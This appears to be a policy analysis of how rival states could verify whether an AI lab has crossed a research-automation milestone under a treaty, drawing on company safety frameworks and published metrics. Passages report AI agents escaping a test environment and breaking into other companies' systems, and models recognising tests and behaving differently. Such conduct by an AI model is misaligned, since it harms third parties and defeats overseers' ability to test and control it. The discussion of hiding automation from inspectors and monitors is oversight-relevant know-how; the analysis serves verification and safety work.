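Readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario disagreed about how much protection a shortage of chips gives. One thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If the first reader is right, finding 98.5 per cent of the world's chips would not be enough.

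The AI Futures Project's researchers would worry much more about covert projects if an agreement began after AI had automated coding. One reason, according to Scher, is that a secret project needs both chips and rare human experts until AI systems can do the research, and only chips after that. A triggered agreement would impose its limits at about that point, so any site that A had already hidden could use AI systems for all its research from the start.

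Before the trigger fires, however, A has little reason to use a hidden site, because its legal data centres are far larger. If it wants to conceal a crossing, it will probably keep the research in those data centres.

### What changes inside a known laboratory

Suppose A's laboratory hands nine-tenths of its research to AI systems without moving any chips. Its electricity use may hardly change, because the chips were already busy. The change would show up in its budget, how its staff spend their time and what the chips are used for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking such changes, and the table shows the ten that measure how far automation has gone.

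| Metric | Possible sign of a crossing | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | AI succeeds without help | High | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | AI alone does as well as a mixed team | Moderate | Costly, and results depend on the tasks |
| Computing needed to reach a given score | A large and lasting fall | Moderate to high | Better data or larger training runs may be the cause |
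| Staff surveys | Very large savings of time | High | Answers are subjective |
| AI's part in major decisions | Managers adopt AI proposals with little change | Low to moderate | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Staff time | Less research, more directing and checking of AI | Moderate | Company priorities also change |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people, with wider gaps between them | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding |
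| Use of computing power | More inference for internal work | Moderate to high | Efficiency gains can mask the change |
| Computing as a share of research spending | A rising share | High | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Permissions given to AI | AI can start large training runs alone | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The other four cover safety and supervision, such as how often reviewers find faults in AI-generated work and how often AI systems try to subvert it. B would want to know these things, but could not learn from them whether A had crossed the milestone.

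One metric is rarely enough, and spending is an example. Chan and colleagues define the computing share as the cost of computing for research divided by all research spending. A laboratory that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a share of 75 per cent. If it spends another $4 billion on running AI researchers, the share rises to 83 per cent, but it would rise to the same figure if the money went to a larger training run. To tell these apart, B would also need to know how the computing was split between training and internal inference.

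Internal inference is probably the hardest of these signs to disguise, because AI systems that do research have to run on chips. If a laboratory's internal inference grew much faster than its service to customers, the laboratory would have to explain the extra computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a similar example, in which a major AI company claims to have spent a billion dollars of computing on weather simulations. But the growth could have an innocent explanation, such as testing a new product or generating data to train the next model.

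Records of how staff spend their time would provide more direct evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their day between tasks. A steady shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss time researchers spend thinking away from their computers, and employees might object to being monitored this way.

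Headcount could even rise as a laboratory automates its research. While AI does most of the work but still needs people for a few tasks, those people become more valuable, and the laboratory may hire more of them. Chan and colleagues give the example of research in which AI has automated almost everything except setting the overall direction. Progress might stay fairly slow until AI took over that last task and then speed up dramatically, with only a small change in the metrics. A treaty milestone set at nine-tenths automation could therefore trigger too early or, if the last tenth were automated quickly, leave very little time.

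Many of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened. Test scores can give earlier warning, but they are poor predictors of when a laboratory will let AI do the work.

A laboratory hiding a crossing would have a strong reason to falsify the figures. Chan and colleagues recognise that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the results or collect the data themselves. Outsiders can roughly estimate only a few of the metrics from public sources, mainly the number of researchers and the broad use of computing power. The rest come from inside the company, and Chan and colleagues consider several of them commercially sensitive. They wrote for companies and their own governments, so they do not work out how a foreign rival could trust the results.

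B would also need figures from well before the crossing. If it first saw the laboratory's accounts when it became suspicious, it could not tell whether a computing share of 83 per cent was new or had been normal for years.

### Which checks could expose the change

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms fits the treaty problem better because it assumes that the parties distrust each other. But it covers a ban on certain AI research, while a triggered agreement allows the research and depends on who is doing it. The second column of the table adapts 17 of the mechanisms to a triggered agreement.

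| Mechanism | Could it show a crossing? | Does it need A's cooperation? | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Yes, if the employee knows how much AI does | Only for legal protection inside A | Yes |
| Intelligence gathering on known and unknown targets | Yes, with good access | No | Yes |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International search warrants | Yes, if records survive | Yes | Needs a new legal body |
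| Lie detection | Only as a reason to look further | Yes | No, it is unreliable |
| Resident auditors, records on request, monitoring software and controlled workplaces | Yes, by showing who directs the work | Yes | Mostly, but foreign oversight of staff devices would be new |
| Statements signed by several employees | Only if they are honest | Yes | Yes |
| Automated code review, and advance review of research plans and publications | Perhaps, if the files show who did the work | Yes | Partly |
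| Independent tests of models | They show what AI can do, not what it does | Yes | Partly |
| Monitoring the content of inference | Yes, very directly | Yes | No |
| Monitoring chip activity | Perhaps, through a shift towards inference | Yes | No |

The other 11 would reveal little about a crossing. Some encourage people to comply, some monitor chip design and manufacture or the methods and data used in training, and one uses sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Others would keep capable AI from being built, spread or used for research. That might prevent a crossing, but it would amount to the standing ban the parties had chosen not to sign.

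Monitoring the content of inference would give the clearest answer. A program would check what users and AI systems ask a model to do, what tools it uses and what it produces, and would flag AI research. AI companies already screen their services for forbidden uses this way, so Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. The hard part would be proving to foreign inspectors that the program had seen everything. Users or models might also disguise the work. Scher does not discuss it, but a program used for a treaty trigger would also have to distinguish a scientist who asks an AI to test an idea from an AI that thought of the idea and assigned the test to another AI.

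A program could do this without showing inspectors the research itself, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Automation helps because AI systems log their work in detail, and monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A laboratory run by AI could therefore leave a better record than one run by people, as long as A doesn't control which records inspectors see.

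Using resident auditors is a less ambitious proposal and much closer to being ready. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor who spent every day in an AI laboratory could see whether researchers were arguing over experiments or approving a list that an AI had written. But the auditor would need to understand the research, and A would suspect that any auditor who understood it well was spying.

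Model tests are weaker evidence. Scher notes that testers cannot currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a poor score would not clear A.

Almost everything in the table that could reveal a crossing requires A to give outsiders access, and most of that access has to be arranged before the crossing. If a triggered agreement requires only self-reported tests until the milestone, B has only its spies and whatever A's employees choose to tell it.

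### What employees might reveal

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and both are available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. Scher models rewards on the programme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards under a treaty would need another source of funding, because nobody could count on collecting a fine from A.

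The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling B within six months, and that they decide independently. If 2,000 people know, the chance of a leak is 86 per cent. It falls to 39 per cent with 500 people and 5 per cent with 50. In the earlier comparison, a 50 per cent chance of discovery was enough to make A comply. On these assumptions, the chance of a leak reaches that level when about 700 people know.

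The MIRI researcher says the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff between them, but thinks only hundreds are critical. When a laboratory first crosses the milestone, most of its researchers will probably notice that AI is doing their work, so the risk of exposure is highest in the early months. Later, the same automation lets managers run the laboratory with far fewer people, leaving fewer potential informants.

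B would still need more evidence after a leak, since one engineer might know only one team's work. Interviews could help B learn about the rest, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee each interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher whose government was hiding the crossing would be unlikely to speak freely in front of that official. Signed statements from several employees would be cheaper, though Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

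### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. This deterrence would work only if rivals can observe each other's progress. If they can, a hidden crossing would not stay hidden for long, even without inspectors.

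Scher thinks AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A foreign agency that could steal a model could probably also read researchers' internal messages about how much work the model does. Spies might therefore obtain most of Chan and colleagues' metrics without anybody's cooperation.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers why AI companies might want to automate research in secret, and lists reasons they might fail to keep it secret. Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out. Employees would be more likely to talk as the development became more important and more people knew. A company might also need contact with customers to train its best models, which would force it to offer an up-to-date model to the public. B could then buy access and test it.

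The last of these is the weakest obstacle for a hider, since a company does not have to sell its best model. Foreign spies are a more serious problem, but A would know about them too. A government that decided to hide a crossing could tighten the laboratory's security the same day, and B might lose its access just when it needed it.

Scher is less confident than *Superintelligence Strategy* that intelligence agencies would succeed. He thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical presence and it needs relatively few of them. Teague and colleagues point out that this kind of deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten's results suggest that B could locate large sites but not small ones.

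The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. B can probably see that A is building enormous data centres and selling better models every few months, which may be enough to judge whether A is a serious competitor. But to learn whether and when a laboratory had crossed the milestone, B would need a spy or an employee with unusually good access.

B would also have to recognise what it saw. The leading country will probably cross first, while its rival still relies on people for much of its research. B's analysts would therefore be looking for signs of a kind of laboratory their own country had never run. They might dismiss a real crossing as exaggeration by A's engineers, or mistake heavy use of coding tools for full automation.

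## How AI developers have reported their own milestones

Several AI companies have promised to take certain precautions once a model reaches a stated capability, and each company decides for itself whether its model has reached it. A company can also rewrite its promise, so the comparison with a treaty is loose. But these companies have had to judge whether their own research has passed a threshold, as A would have to.

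### How three companies define the threshold

The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

| Company and threshold | Definition | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every researcher would have in 2024 | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Security controls |
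| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The same | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or has probably helped to double the speed of AI progress | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger security and monitoring, and outside review of the risk report if the public version omits important facts |
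| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI progress to about twice its 2020–2024 rate | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same | The same, with still tighter security |

A laboratory where AI did nine-tenths of the research would meet the milestone in the example treaty. It might not meet the strictest of these thresholds, because people would still be doing a tenth of the work and progress might not have sped up enough.

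The halt in OpenAI's framework is the toughest consequence in the table, but it is less firm than it looks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release even a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

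According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

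Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that its models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. Countries A and B would have the same difficulty. A company that wanted to keep going could also easily persuade itself that a rival was close behind.

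### Anthropic's changing definition

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. But the company said ruling this out was getting harder, and that the assessments it relied on were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

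Two weeks later, the rewritten policy dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one. This looks bad, but the practical effect was smaller than it sounds. Reaching the lower threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to publish a case that the model was not dangerously misaligned, and Anthropic now covers that risk in regular reports whether or not a model passes a research threshold.

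Anthropic then revised the new threshold twice. In April it clarified that "double the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If computing power and efficiency normally combine to give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means two years' worth of gains in one, or 81-fold. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress continued at the same rate, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue steadily rather than accelerate out of control. It acknowledged in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

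The July revision would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a laboratory could hand almost all its research to AI and still stay below a threshold based on speed if something else, such as a shortage of chips, was slowing it down. Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, and there is no evidence that it made the change to avoid an obligation. But a government nearing a milestone could make a similar change for worse reasons, and B would find it hard to tell the difference. A treaty should therefore require both parties to agree to any new reading of the clause.

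Critics disagree about whether a sharper definition would help. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls for concrete thresholds that the company sets in advance and outsiders judge. But one of 25 AI researchers surveyed by Field, Douglas and Krueger warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic's experience suggests that this warning has some merit, but a vague clause is easier to evade.

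### What the companies have published

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based its claim of success on its own measurements. OpenAI did not state in the post whether it had also reached its High threshold for self-improvement, although an intern of this kind sounds fairly close to the engineering assistant for every researcher that the threshold describes.

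EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises more figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, its AI agents completed without human help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers might have changed what they asked the agents to do. The figures would exaggerate the improvement if the tasks had become easier, and understate it if they had become harder.

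Anthropic has also published figures. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August it estimated how much of its research and engineering Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The table lists this estimate beside other published measures. The fourth row is calculated from OpenAI's report that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday.

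| Measure | Company and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that AI leads | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |
| Tasks of two to four hours that AI completes alone | OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% |
| New code that AI writes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 2026 | 75% or more |
| AI's share of all working time, human and AI | OpenAI, August 2026 | 76% |
| Research work in which AI at least collaborates | Anthropic, August 2026 | More than 90% |

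A milestone of nine-tenths could thus be years away or already passed, depending on which row the negotiators chose. A government could hide that it had passed the milestone by reporting the lowest of these numbers, without falsifying any of them.

Chinese developers do not appear to publish such figures regularly. Several release models that anyone can download and test, but these tests don't show how the developers themselves use the models. Without earlier figures, the United States would have little to compare with a later Chinese declaration.

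Employees have also volunteered a good deal of information. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed the company at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 4, AI systems start most of the work themselves, and people step in only when something goes wrong. A foreign analyst could learn more from remarks like these than from many satellite images, but A could quickly stop them by classifying the work.

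Bodkin and colleagues note that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits. They suggest testing whether staff understand their research instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This might suit a treaty better than the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, because a laboratory could understate a percentage more easily than its staff could fake an understanding of work they had not done. But the auditors would have to work inside the laboratory and hear about its best ideas, which a rival government would want to learn.

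### Disputes over what had happened

OpenAI has publicly declared one crossing of its Critical level, in cybersecurity. The question of whether it had reached that level first came up in July 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked, according to Fortune (2026). Another view in the same article was that the threshold might require a more severe attack, such as one that gives control over a computer's operating system. Experts could not agree on whether the break-in met the definition, even though the facts were largely public by then.

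In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a newer model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had begun restricting Astra more than three weeks before that declaration, based on preliminary evidence. A treaty could likewise require states to report as soon as they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, rather than only when they are sure it has.

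Outsiders have had less chance to check research automation. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside bodies, including American and British government institutes, helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the results can be unreliable even if the developer is honest.

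Anthropic has recently limited which staff see its most sensitive findings. Until July 2026 it promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. It cites its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling B within six months, as assumed earlier for illustration, 200 people would give an 18 per cent chance of a leak. That is well below the 50 per cent that made A comply in the earlier comparison.

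### Why openness is easy at the moment

OpenAI had good reasons to announce its research intern. Meeting a public goal on time is likely to impress investors and recruits, and the announcement led to no limits on its research. Companies are probably more tempted to exaggerate their progress than to hide it at present, but that would reverse under an agreement triggered by a milestone.

Some executives seem to want limits. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay the same weekend calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Such people might push for an honest report inside a company, but they might have less influence once a government decided that the lead was a matter of national security.

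Astra is better evidence of honesty than the intern, because declaring that crossing created burdens for OpenAI. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing needs. OpenAI also had to move work on Astra into more secure systems. In the week after it imposed those restrictions, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers quickly shifted chips to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

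The restriction therefore moved the work more than it reduced it, and OpenAI could still plan to release the model. A treaty that froze all large training runs would be far more burdensome. The July break-ins had also made a denial less believable, much as African countries with frequent meningitis epidemics could not plausibly report none. OpenAI's candour about Astra is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could hide a milestone and expected to lose its lead by reporting it.

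### What the law requires and what new bills would add

Neither California's SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report on research automation. SB-53 does prohibit large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. It also protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger. An employee who reported only that AI was now doing most of the research might not be protected, because that is neither illegal nor obviously catastrophic.

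The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring companies to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally, to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for employees nationwide.

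Only the AI Incident Reporting Act deals directly with research automation, but it would cover only abilities that an internal model had shown "when unprompted". Researchers normally tell their models what to work on, so a company could argue that it did not have to report a model that did most of the company's research on instruction.

IFP wants companies to publish much more about automation but advises against making this compulsory. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, protection for employees and the documents that describe how models should behave. OpenAI wants the law to go further and require companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and reporting rules. A duty to report publicly would help B directly. Confidential reports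 to the Department of Commerce would make it harder for an American company to hide a milestone from Washington, but Washington could still decide not to tell Beijing.
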